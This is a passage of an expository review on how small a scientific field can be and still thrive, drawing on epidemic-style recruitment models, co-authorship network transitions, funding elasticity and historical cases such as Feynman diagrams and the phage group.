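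A small field is unlikely to produce more papers than its members can read. If 200 researchers each contribute to two papers a year, with four authors on each paper, they produce 100 papers, or about two a week. Any member could read them all. In a field that produces 10,000 papers a year, that would mean reading 27 a day. A small field may still suffer from crowding if it depends on the journals and referees of a much larger one, but making the small field smaller wouldn't help.

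### Can researchers be too closely connected?

Kenna and Berche assume in their model that each pair of colleagues who exchange ideas makes the group better. But the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that extra communication can make a community less reliable. This can happen when everybody hears the same evidence at the same time, which is more likely in a small field.

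In Zollman's model, researchers choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows this. In each round, those who think the new method is better try it and share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Using the old method produces no evidence about the new one. If everyone comes to prefer the old method, the tests stop and the community never finds out that it was wrong.

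Suppose the old method works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 trials, the new method will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46 per cent of cases. If ten researchers each run 1,000 trials and pool the results, the new method will still succeed less than half the time in about 42 per cent of cases. In a fully connected community, all ten see this result and become more doubtful of the new method, and after a few unlucky rounds they may all give up on it. If they sit in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, a misleading result takes longer to affect the others, so somebody is more likely to keep testing the new method until better results come in. The ring is more likely to settle on the better method but takes longer to agree.

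Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), applies this to stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most specialists dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. The paper also shows that strong initial opinions, like poor communication, can keep a community from dropping a good idea too soon. If those opinions are strong enough, the fully connected community does better, because stubborn members keep testing while everyone benefits from the shared results.

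*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model with a wider range of settings and finds that sparse connections help only when the problem is hard, meaning that the community is small, each round brings little data and the two methods are nearly equal. With easier problems, almost every community finds the better method, and well-connected ones find it sooner. If the new method worked 55 per cent of the time, for example, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000 trials would make it look worse than the old one.

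This result removes most of the argument for limiting communication in established fields. The argument is stronger in young fields, which often have few researchers and weak evidence. But the model leaves out much of what colleagues give one another, such as new techniques and corrections of mistakes, so even in young fields it is a poor reason to keep researchers apart. It is a better reason to support someone who wants to continue with an idea others have dropped.

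Some evidence from real research suggests that independence matters. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, used the results of a large automated experimental programme to check 51,292 published claims about how particular drugs or other chemicals affect particular genes. Claims from a single paper matched the programme's results 19 per cent more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers matched them 45.5 per cent more often.

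For 2,493 claims with more than one published finding, they also looked at who had done the work. Claims replicated less often when the same authors appeared on many of the papers and used similar methods, and more often when separate teams had used different methods. A mismatch doesn't prove that the original claim was false, because a drug can affect a gene in one type of cell and not in another. The claims also weren't assigned to communities at random. Still, shared authors and methods could plausibly explain the lower replication rate, because a team that reuses a method can repeat any mistake in it.

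The results on team size and crowded fields concern a possible maximum, and they give no reason to think that a small field must grow before it can do good work. The work on communication is relevant to the minimum, but it doesn't establish a minimum number of researchers. In Zollman's model, a larger community is more likely to find the better method, partly because it is more likely to include someone who keeps testing, but its reliability rises gradually, without a threshold. Independent checking requires at least two groups that don't share authors and preferably don't share methods, so a single institute of thirty researchers might not meet the requirement even though two separate groups of three could.

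## What makes enough researchers enter a new field?

A new field has to recruit all its researchers from outside, even if it consists of only two independent groups of three. Some are students choosing a first topic, and others are established scientists who give up an old one. The most detailed models of this process are adapted from epidemiology and treat the spread of an idea like the spread of a virus.

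### How Feynman diagrams spread

Feynman diagrams are line drawings that help physicists organise long calculations about particles. In the quantum theory of electromagnetism, a second-order calculation has about ten terms and an eighth-order one has nearly a thousand, so physicists badly needed a way to keep track of them. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, studied how the diagrams spread after Freeman Dyson showed how to use them. They went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States and Japan (1949 to 1954) and the Soviet Union (1952 to 1959) and counted the authors who used the diagrams.

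More than 80 per cent of the early users were graduate students or postdocs. Nearly all had been in repeated contact with other users before they published work using the diagrams, and the study mentions only one case of physicists learning the method well enough to use it from articles or textbooks alone. In the Soviet Union, where the Cold War had cut off informal contact with American physicists, the diagrams spread later and more slowly.

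In 2008, some of the same researchers applied a similar model to six other fields. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, divide a population of N people into four classes. S people are susceptible, meaning that they could take up the subject but haven't. E people have met it and are learning it, I people are publishing on it, and R people have stopped. The numbers change over time as follows:

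dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

New susceptible people, such as students, arrive at rate Λ. Active researchers draw susceptible people into training at rate β. Training takes 1/κ years on average, though further contact with active researchers can shorten it (the ρ term). People then stay active for 1/γ years.

While almost everyone is still susceptible, an active researcher recruits β people a year for 1/γ years, and so brings in R0 = β/γ new researchers on average. This average, called the reproduction number, falls to R0 × S/N when only a fraction S/N of the population is still susceptible. For research on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, R0 was 1.87, so each researcher would bring in fewer than one newcomer on average once less than 53 per cent of the population was still susceptible.

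| Field | R0 | Susceptible people at the start | Years of training | Years active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prions and scrapie | 1.9 | 14,262 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 2.4 | 9,057 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 14 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 11,627 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 30,464 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 930 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The model fits all six growth curves well, but it has up to nine adjustable quantities per field, and some of the fitted values are hard to believe. They imply that physicists trained for four years to study cosmic strings and then gave up after seven months. The R0 of 64 for inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, is also uncertain. The number of authors in that field grew almost linearly, and Bettencourt and colleagues note that the fit depends mainly on the supply of susceptible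 people and much less on the contact rate, from which they calculate R0.

The estimates for Feynman diagrams vary even more. For the United States, the average R0 was about 7 in the simplest model, 23 in a model with a training period and 15 in one that also included sceptics. For Japan, the three figures were 17, 105 and 65. The size of each estimate depends mostly on how long people keep using the diagrams, which is very hard to estimate from six years of data. In two of the American fits, the best-fitting lifetime was 40 years, the longest that Bettencourt and colleagues had allowed.

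Every field in both studies grew, so the studies can't show how often a new subject has a reproduction number below 1. The models are more useful for explaining what such a number would mean.

### Recruitment per researcher and headcount

Suppose researchers stay in a field for ten years on average and potential recruits are plentiful. A large field has 500 researchers, each of whom brings in 0.09 newcomers a year, or 0.9 over a career. A small field has 20 researchers, each of whom brings in 0.11 a year, or 1.1 over a career. If we ignore training time, the large field shrinks by 1 per cent a year and the small one grows by 1 per cent.

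| Years from now | Large field, reproduction number 0.9 | Small field, reproduction number 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 20 |
| 25 | 389 | 26 |
| 50 | 303 | 33 |
| 100 | 184 | 54 |

The large field is below the threshold and the small one is above it. Adding 200 people to the large field would only delay its decline, unless the new people were better at recruiting.

A funder can still sustain a field with a reproduction number of 0.9 by bringing in outsiders. If two arrive every year, the field settles at 200 researchers whether it began with 20 or 500, because at that size the arrivals replace the 1 per cent who leave each year without a successor. On average, each outsider brings in 0.9 others, who bring in 0.81 more, and so on, for a total of ten researchers including the outsider. With a reproduction number of 0.5, the total would be only two.

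A field's size matters more when we allow for chance. If people join and leave at random at the rates above, a field with a reproduction number of 1.1 has a 62 per cent chance of eventually dying out if it starts with five people, 15 per cent if it starts with 20 and less than 1 per cent if it starts with 50. With a reproduction number of 2, a field that starts with five people has only a 3 per cent chance of dying out. Small size is therefore a risk mainly for fields that barely replace their members, and the risk falls gradually as they grow.

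The threshold would be sharper if researchers in a tiny field found it harder to recruit. For example, the reproduction number might be 0.8 with ten people and 1.2 with fifty, and the minimum size for growth would then be somewhere in between. Bettencourt and colleagues suggested a version of their model in which active researchers help enlarge the pool of potential recruits, but they did not fit this version to data.

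Their data on quantum computing show a pattern that resembles a critical mass but may have other explanations. While fewer than about 1,000 new authors entered the field each year, the number of papers rose in proportion to the number of new authors. Above that level, doubling the number of new authors went with about 2.6 times as many papers. The change came around 1994 and 1995, when physicists and computer scientists found new algorithms and ways to test them. Established authors also write papers, so the number of papers per new author can rise as a field ages even if nobody becomes more productive.

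### Why it is hard to go first

Recruitment is probably harder in a tiny field, because a researcher who enters early has few readers, few referees who understand the work and few departments that want to hire them. Suppose staying in an old field is worth 10 to each researcher, and moving to a new one is worth 4 plus 0.2 for each person already there. With ten people in the new field, moving is worth 6, so nobody moves. With fifty it would be worth 14, so everyone would gain if forty more moved together. This is a coordination problem, and a funder could solve it by announcing forty posts at once, much as a conditional pledge solves the problem of the school lawsuit in critical mass theory.

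Entering a field early also has advantages, because nobody has solved the easy problems yet. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written by Luke Muehlhauser for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2017, includes the recollections of Douglas Baird, a scholar of law and economics. Baird said he got tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. He also remembered getting an article into a major law review within four days of having the idea. Scholars at Chicago had worked on law and economics since the 1940s, so he wasn't among the very first, but his experience suggests that newcomers can do very well before a field gets crowded.

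Early entrants may do much worse if a neighbouring field is hostile. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. According to one cryonicist's history, professional societies in cryobiology denied promotion to members associated with cryonics, asked some to resign and changed their rules to keep others out. Muehlhauser warns that this account may be biased. If it is roughly right, cryobiologists interested in cryonics risked their standing in their own field before there were jobs for them in cryonics.

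### What it costs to change topic

Money can compensate scientists for some of these risks. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much it takes to get them to change topics. He studied calls for proposals in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. According to the American Council on Science and Health, he measured how much a scientist would have to change topic by comparing the wording of the call with that of the scientist's earlier abstracts.

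Myers found that scientists were much more likely to apply to calls close to their existing work. He compared how much distance discouraged applications with how much money encouraged them, and used this to estimate how much extra money would make up for a given change of topic. His model also accounted for competition, since a generous call attracts more applicants and lowers each one's chance of winning.

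Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that it took roughly $4 million to get a researcher to change topic by 30 per cent, when a typical call had only $2–3 million to share among its winners. An earlier draft used a different measure. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives a figure of an extra $1 million a year for a change that Myers called "qualitatively small".

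These sums pay for research on the new topic, not for the switch itself, and the published paper suggests that targeted calls may be worth their extra cost because more productive scientists apply. A funder can't estimate the cost of a new field by multiplying $4 million by the number of scientists wanted, because the figure comes from biomedical researchers, many of whom have laboratories to adapt, and concerns moves between existing topics. A mathematician might move for less, or might refuse any sum to join a field with no prospect of a permanent job.

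Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. A single grant may therefore bring researchers into a field only temporarily, and the field will shrink again unless they train students who stay or the funder keeps paying.

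Students are probably easier to attract, since they have no old topic to give up. Myers's estimate doesn't cover students, but the early users of Feynman diagrams fit this explanation. But students take time to train, between about 1.4 and 5 years in the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues modelled.

### Do leading scientists keep newcomers out?

Some senior physicists resisted Feynman diagrams. For several weeks, J. Robert Oppenheimer held up Dyson's efforts to recruit users at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, until Hans Bethe intervened. In Moscow, Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his seminar and told an interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions.

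One of the models by Bettencourt and colleagues includes sceptics, who win over susceptible people just as users of a new idea do. This has the same effect as vaccination, because people who become sceptics can no longer take up the idea. If the idea's reproduction number (R0) is 3, for example, it can't begin to spread when more than two-thirds of a fixed population are already sceptics or have lost interest. This model fitted the data on Feynman diagrams best, but the early data couldn't show whether users or sceptics would win. Bettencourt and colleagues knew that the diagrams had won, so they reported only fits in which users had the higher reproduction number.

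Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, used the deaths of prominent scientists as a natural experiment on this kind of resistance. They studied 452 life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. Using an algorithm that groups papers by content, they found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared each with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

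After a star died, people who had written papers with the star published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the rise outweighed the fall. Total output went up by about 5 per cent, though that estimate is also consistent with no change.

Scientists who had worked in other fields wrote most of the extra papers. These papers addressed central questions in the subfield but drew on research from outside it. They were also unusually influential. Non-collaborators wrote about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations, but no more papers that ranked in the bottom quarter.

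Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators were in a position to limit access to money or publication. There was suggestive evidence that fewer also entered where the researchers were a tight-knit group.

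A leading scientist therefore seems to affect who works on a subject more than how many people do. These scientists kept their collaborators working in the subfield and discouraged outsiders from entering, and the two effects partly cancelled. The subfields were also well established, with about 76 papers each when the scientist died. In a subject with only five people, losing the best-known one might remove the main reason for anyone to join.

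### Outside causes and deliberate field-building

Fields can grow without becoming more attractive, because science as a whole is growing. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) estimates that the number of scientific publications has increased by 5.08 per cent a year since 1945. If researchers stay in a field for ten years, growth of 5 per cent a year requires a reproduction number of about 1.5. A field at that level is well above the threshold but is growing only as fast as the rest of science.

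This makes a field's share of all papers a useful second measure. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) applies it to 1,456,403 papers posted to the online repository arXiv up to 2018, covering physics, mathematics, computer science and other subjects. The repository doubled in size every six years, so a field that took ten years to double would have lost more than a third of its share in that time. Over about 30 years, attention shifted from high-energy physics to computer science and, more recently, economics. A falling share doesn't mean a field is too small, since institutions may still be hiring in it.

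The number of authors grew differently across the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues modelled, partly because of outside events. Research on H5N1 began to grow rapidly after the first human cases in 1997. Carbon nanotube research started with about 500 people who were nearly ready to contribute, many of whom already worked on similar forms of carbon. Quantum computing grew very slowly for more than twenty years before it sped up, so anyone judging it after ten years would probably have called it a failure.

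Funders have also built fields on purpose. Open Philanthropy's main conclusion is that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. In its most detailed example, bioethics, philanthropists spent perhaps $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. One institute they funded had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent required one in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984.

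Bioethics also grew in the United States because heart transplants and research scandals had created a demand for ethical advice, and the American Medical Association had left the subject alone. European doctors faced the same new technology, but their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics and European bioethicists had much less influence, so new technology was not enough to create a powerful new profession. The comparison doesn't show what the donations achieved, because the United States differed from Europe both in having the donors and in having a medical association that stayed out of the subject. Muehlhauser's impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, though he says it is hard to know.

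Law and economics shows more clearly how funders can increase recruitment. The legal scholar Henry Manne raised money for a fellowship that paid economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows got academic jobs, where they could train others. He also ran economics courses for law professors, who already had posts and students. Both programmes added people who could recruit others, which a field most needs when its reproduction number is below 1.

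Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines, also had donors and decades of committed advocates, but they grew very little. Muehlhauser suggests that the advocates hurt their own cause by courting the public before they had done much technical work and by disparaging the scientists they most needed to recruit. He also accepts a simpler explanation, that scientists stayed away because they doubted the central claims. If so, more fellowships would have helped little.

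## Does a field form when its co-authors become connected?

Hundreds of researchers can study a subject without ever working with one another. Some network researchers therefore take it as a sign that a field has formed when joint papers connect most of its authors. This often happens quite suddenly, but at very different sizes in different fields.

### How a network becomes connected

In a co-authorship network, each author is a node, and two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. A component is a set of authors connected by chains of links. If Ann has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, all three are in the same component, even if Ann and Carla have never met. A giant component is one that contains most of the authors.

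Suppose a new subject has 12 researchers in four teams of three, and each team has published one paper. Each team has 3 co-authorship links, for a total of 12, and each author has 2. The largest component contains 25 per cent of the authors. Then a member of one team writes a paper with a member of another. This adds only one link, but the largest component now contains half of the authors. Two more papers like it can connect all 12, which would bring the largest component to 100 per cent of the authors but raise the average number of links per author only from 2 to 2.5.

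Physicists call this kind of change percolation, after how water passes through porous rock once enough pores connect. If links form at random in a large network, a giant component appears when the average number of links per node passes one. Co-authorship networks usually need a higher average, because many of their links join people who are already connected. A paper by four people gives each of them three links but connects them to nobody outside the team.

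Most established disciplines have a giant component. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman examined papers from 1995 to 1999 and found that the giant component contained 57 per cent of authors in computer science, 71 per cent in theoretical high-energy physics and 93 per cent in biomedicine. The biomedical component had about 1.4 million authors, and the next largest had 49. Smaller subjects can also become connected over time. According to *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (2016), researchers who studied physics teaching worked more or less independently in the 1980s, but by the 2000s the largest component contained 68 per cent of the researchers in the field.

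### How many authors it takes

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, followed the networks of nine fields as they grew. They found that the number of links rose with the number of authors according to a simple formula:

E = E_i N^α

N is the number of people who have published in the field so far, E is the number of links between them, and E_i and α are constants that differ between fields. Since every link has two ends, the average number of links per author is 2E/N, or 2E_i N^(α−1). As the field grows, this average stays the same if α, the densification exponent, is 1, and rises if α is above 1.

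For quantum computing, E_i is 0.38 and α is 1.22, which gives these figures:

| Authors so far | Total links | Average links per author | Share of all possible pairs with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 1.8 | 3.7% |
| 171 | 201 | 2.4 | 1.4% |
| 7,518 | about 20,400 | 5.4 | 0.07% |

As the field grows, each author therefore has more co-authors, but they make up a smaller share of the field. The giant component began to form when the field had 171 authors. The formula tends to underestimate the number of links in small networks. It gives an average of 2.4 links per author at that point, but Bettencourt and Kaiser measured 2.85.

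The network transition size, N_net, is the cumulative number of authors at which this happens. It varied enormously between the nine fields:

| Field | N_net | Authors by the end of the data | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 | 66,629 | 1.05 |
| Prions and scrapie | 61 | 14,620 | 1.12 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 | 3,410 | 1.38 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 | 4,190 | 1.17 |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 7,518 | 1.22 |
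| Cosmic strings | 228 | 2,292 | 1.21 |
| String theory | 915 | 25,022 | 1.36 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 | 333,990 | 1.36 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 | 36,984 | 1.27 |

The largest figure is about 350 times the smallest, so these data don't support a single minimum size for all fields. Figures can differ widely even between similar fields. Inflation and string theory are both branches of theoretical physics with nearly the same α, but string theory needed eight times as many authors. The figure also depends on how broadly one defines a field. Carbon nanotubes are part of nanotechnology, so a funder interested in nanotubes could take either 157 or 1,460 as the relevant number.

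The lowest figures are probably the least meaningful. Bettencourt and Kaiser fitted a curve relating N_net to the share of authors in the largest component at the transition. On that curve, the share is about 11 per cent in quantum computing and 2 per cent in sustainability science, so the component is only starting to grow. In bird flu it is about a third of 18 people, and those six could have written a single paper together.

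N_net also counts everyone who has ever published in the field, including those who have left. If ten people join a field every year and each stays for five years, the field will have had 170 authors after 17 years, but only about 50 of them will still be active. So these numbers don't measure the minimum viable field size, which counts active researchers.

Bettencourt and Kaiser were more interested in how the transition happens than in its size. They argue that the same mathematics describes all nine fields near the transition, just as physicists can describe the boiling of water and carbon dioxide with the same mathematics near a critical point, although the two boil at different temperatures. Their results suggest that a field near its transition looks like a chain of close-knit groups, each with a few links to the next. They call the evidence suggestive, since the data for most of the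 fields were noisy near the transition.

### Many authors but no connected field

Cold fusion attracted many authors, but their co-authorship network never became connected. In 1989, two chemists in Utah claimed to have produced nuclear fusion near room temperature, and many laboratories failed to reproduce their result. *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008) counted 871 papers and 1,637 authors on the subject between 1980 and 2005. Eight of the nine fields in the table had fewer authors at their transitions. But cold fusion's densification exponent was 0.99 ± 0.02, so the average number of co-authors did not rise as the literature grew, and no giant component formed.

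Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of any solid experimental or theoretical proof that could have united many small, separate efforts. Ackermann (2006), in *Failed information epidemics*, gives a similar account of cold fusion and of polywater, a supposed new form of water. In both cases, an exciting claim drew in many scientists, who published intensively until the claim did not hold up. If this explanation is right, the researchers remained scattered because they had no reliable result to build on, and more joint papers would not have saved the subject.

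Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, conclude that "pathological" fields seemingly never make the transition, but cold fusion was the only such field they studied. Another possible explanation for its scattered network is that, once the subject had a bad reputation, scientists elsewhere refused to co-author papers with those who still worked on it.

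The densification exponent is also a poor guide to whether a field is healthy. Bird flu research had an exponent of 1.05 ± 0.03, not much higher than cold fusion's, yet its co-authorship network did form a giant component. Many networks that aren't research fields also have exponents above 1. In *Graph Evolution*, Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos found an exponent of 1.12 for emails at a European research institution, the same as for prion research, and 1.11 for the network of actors and films.

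### A test on fifty topics

Most of the fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser studied were well-known successes, which makes it hard to tell how common the transition is. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tried to avoid this problem. They took 189,000 articles on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, posted to arXiv between 1992 and 2015. A program sorted the articles into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. It had no information about authors, so it could not group articles by who wrote them.

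In 22 topics, the network made the full transition. Isolated teams first joined into a tree-like component, where long chains connected the groups and the average distance between authors grew as the component expanded. Then enough links formed between distant branches to bring authors closer together again. In another 17 topics, the network stayed tree-like. The remaining topics formed no giant component. The study gives their number as 9 in its text but 11 in its list of results, and only 11 brings the total to 50.

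The number of articles in each topic helps explain the difference. These figures come from the same list:

| Network on arXiv | Topics | Median number of articles | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense giant component | 22 | 1,025 | 450 to 2,677 |
| Tree-like component | 17 | 676 | 196 to 1,595 |
| No giant component | 11 | 369 | 60 to 754 |

Topics with more articles were more likely to become connected, but the article counts of connected and unconnected topics overlap widely. Research on vortices in superconductors formed a dense network with 450 articles, while thermodynamics was still tree-like with 1,574. So even within one part of physics, there was no common threshold in the number of articles.

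Some of the 11 unconnected topics were not real subjects. Three had so few articles that Citron and Way think the program had merely grouped common words. Another was a collection of review articles on unrelated subjects that the program grouped because they used words such as "review" and "comment". Its authors had no shared research interest, so it is reassuring that their network stayed unconnected.

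As a further check, Citron and Way built 100 networks, each from thousands of articles drawn at random from the whole collection. These networks behaved very differently from those of the connected topics, which suggests that having many articles is not enough to produce the pattern. But the comparison can't separate the formation of a field from ordinary collaboration habits. Scientists tend to write several papers on the same subject with some of the same people, so papers on one subject will connect more easily than random papers even if the field has no new shared ideas.

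### What missing papers do to the result

The same field can look connected in one database and scattered in another. When Citron and Way repeated their analysis on 660,000 articles from Web of Science, an index of published research, 27 of the 50 topics developed in a similar way. Ten experimental topics formed large components in Web of Science because it covered them better than arXiv. For example, the mechanical properties of materials had 525 articles and no giant component on arXiv, but 2,345 articles and a dense giant component in Web of Science.

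Bose–Einstein condensates showed the opposite pattern, with 1,020 articles and a dense network on arXiv but only 105 articles and no giant component in the Web of Science data, possibly because the index files work on ultracold atoms under another branch of physics. The co-authorship network for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, stayed tree-like in both databases, with about 400 articles in each. Yet graphene research was clearly already a field, since two physicists had won the Nobel Prize for it in 2010.

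Data that start too late can make a field seem to become connected when it already was. Barabási, Jeong and colleagues found in *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* that the largest components in mathematics and neuroscience grew rapidly after 1991. They attribute this growth to their data starting in 1991. Two mathematicians who had written together in 1989 would look unconnected until a later paper joined them. Barabási and colleagues think that nearly all authors in most fields belong to one component from a very early stage.

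Studies that start with a field's earliest papers largely avoid this problem, but they still leave out co-authorships on other subjects. If two physicists wrote a paper together on nuclear reactions and then separately took up string theory, the string theory network would not show that they had worked together. A new field that grew out of an old, close-knit community could therefore seem to start as isolated groups.

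### What happens when old links expire

The studies above mostly treat links as permanent, so someone who wrote one paper in 1970 and then left research could still connect parts of a network in 2005. Citron and Way tried removing links between two authors who had not written together again within two, five or ten years. In quantum computing and magnetic materials, the giant component was almost as large with a limit of five or ten years as with no limit. In research on transport measurements (how materials conduct heat and electricity), no giant component formed under any of the limits, so for some topics the transition appears only if one counts collaborations that ended long ago.

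*Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (Lee, Goh and colleagues, 2010) used a two-year limit to study network science itself, tracing 5,008 papers by 6,816 authors from 1998 to 2008. It found the same three stages: isolated teams, a tree-like component and a denser network. Very few links caused the large changes. Only 2.8 per cent of new links joined two separate components, and in late 2003 a single paper by four authors attached a sizeable group to the largest component.

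When Lee and colleagues removed links that had been inactive for two years, 86 per cent of the links formed by 2006 had gone by the end of 2008. The largest component still contained at least 10 per cent of authors, but only 272 of the 727 people in it in December 2006 were there two years later. Its survival depended on newcomers and new collaborations as well as on the field's founders.

They found a different pattern in two subjects past their peak: the growth of rough surfaces, and self-organised criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles settle into a state where avalanches of all sizes occur. Papers kept appearing at a steady rate and new authors kept arriving, but with the two-year limit the largest component fell below 1 per cent of authors, a change that counting papers or new authors would not have revealed.

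This result may reflect citation habits more than decline. Lee and colleagues counted a paper as part of a subject if it cited that subject's famous founding paper. As the founding paper became widely known, people in other subjects may have cited it as background without working on the theory. They would add papers and authors to the data but have no reason to collaborate with one another. With only two declining subjects, it is hard to know how much this affected the result.

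### Cause, consequence or habit?

The timing suggests that co-authors usually become connected after a scientific advance. The co-authorship network in quantum computing did not become denser until the new algorithms of 1994 and 1995. Bettencourt and Kaiser also associate more connected networks with the 1984 advances in string theory and the 1982 prion theory. They chose these events with hindsight and matched them to the curves by eye, so this is fairly weak evidence. But it fits their explanation that shared ideas and methods make it easier for people to work together.

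Collaboration could then produce further progress. Kaiser and Bettencourt suggest in *Ideas That Bind* that students and postdocs reinforce the process by carrying techniques between groups. This is plausible, since nearly all early users of Feynman diagrams learned them through personal contact. But co-authorship is only one sign of such contact, and none of these studies shows that fields progress faster because their networks have become connected.

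Working habits affect how connected a field's co-authors become. Mathematicians write with fewer people than neuroscientists do, and their largest component contains a smaller share of authors. The mathematician Lucien Godeaux wrote 644 papers, 643 of them alone. A field of people like him could make great progress without forming a giant component. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that theoretical physics has higher densification exponents than biomedical research partly because its postdocs are shorter, so young physicists move between groups more often. They haven't tested this hypothesis.

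Kaiser and Bettencourt hope the transition could help funders recognise when a new field is "likely to be a 'good bet'". But funders can't know the threshold in advance, because the measured average number of links at the transition ranged from 1.65 in inflation to 4.01 in carbon nanotubes. They could watch the largest component instead, but in sustainability science it began to dominate the network only after more than 6,000 people had published, when the field was already easy to notice without a network analysis.

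A funder who relied on this measure could also make it worthless by paying separate groups to write papers together. This might do harm, because Danchev and colleagues found that claims about drugs and genes replicated less often when the same authors appeared on many of the papers.

To test whether connection predicts success, researchers would need to take several hundred young topics, including ones that later failed, and record how many authors each had and how well connected those authors were. Ten or twenty years later, they could check whether the connected topics survived more often than unconnected ones with the same number of authors. None of these studies made that comparison, so for now a connected network is better evidence that a field has already formed than that it will succeed.

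## Does a young field need its own meetings, journals and informal networks?

Co-authorship records only the contacts that end in a joint paper. Researchers also swap drafts, argue at conferences and warn one another about experiments that don't work. Sociologists began studying these contacts in the 1960s, mostly through the histories of successful fields. More recently, economists have measured what happens when researchers suddenly lose or gain such contacts.

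### Invisible colleges

In the early 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived the old phrase "invisible college" to describe an informal network of researchers at different institutions who exchange results before publication. He thought such a network could hold at most about a hundred people, roughly as many colleagues as one scientist can keep up with. This limit rests on the same idea as Kenna and Berche's upper critical mass, but is much larger.

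Price also held a small conference in his office at Yale for researchers who were starting to study the subject, including the sociologists Diana Crane and Nicholas Mullins. Crane's 1972 book, *Invisible Colleges*, compared rural sociologists who studied how farmers take up new techniques with mathematicians who worked on finite groups. In both fields, a few very productive researchers trained students and collaborated widely, which connected small groups that otherwise had little to do with one another. Newcomers and new ideas mostly reached the rest of the field through them. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985) traces the next decade of research on scientific specialties back to Price and Crane.

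Crane's pattern doesn't show that the network made the fields productive, since successful researchers attract students and co-authors anyway.

Belver Griffith and Mullins, also in 1972, studied several unusually close-knit groups that had changed their fields. These groups typically had an acknowledged intellectual leader, an organiser and a base at one institution. Their most intense period was short. But many forgotten groups must also have had a leader and a base. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, which summarises Mullins's later work, success depends on whether a group has a research programme, and most groups fail. If so, a funder who copied the social arrangements of the successful groups would usually not get the same results.

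### The phage group

The best-known example is the phage group, which helped to found molecular biology. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. They multiply in under an hour and are easy to count, which made them convenient for studying how living things copy themselves. The main sociological study of the group is Mullins's *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972).

The group began with Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, and the microbiologist Salvador Luria, who met at a scientific meeting in Philadelphia at the end of 1940. The following summer they worked together at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. In 1943 they published an experiment showing that bacteria become resistant to a phage through random mutations that occur before they are exposed to it. Alfred Hershey joined them that year. The three worked at different universities, in Nashville, Bloomington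 and St Louis, so the core of the group was never a single laboratory.

At that time, most phage researchers used whatever virus they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories got different results, nobody could tell whether one had made a mistake or the viruses were different. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, and to grow them on the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. This agreement, later nicknamed the phage treaty, required almost no resources and allowed a handful of scattered researchers to build on one another's measurements.

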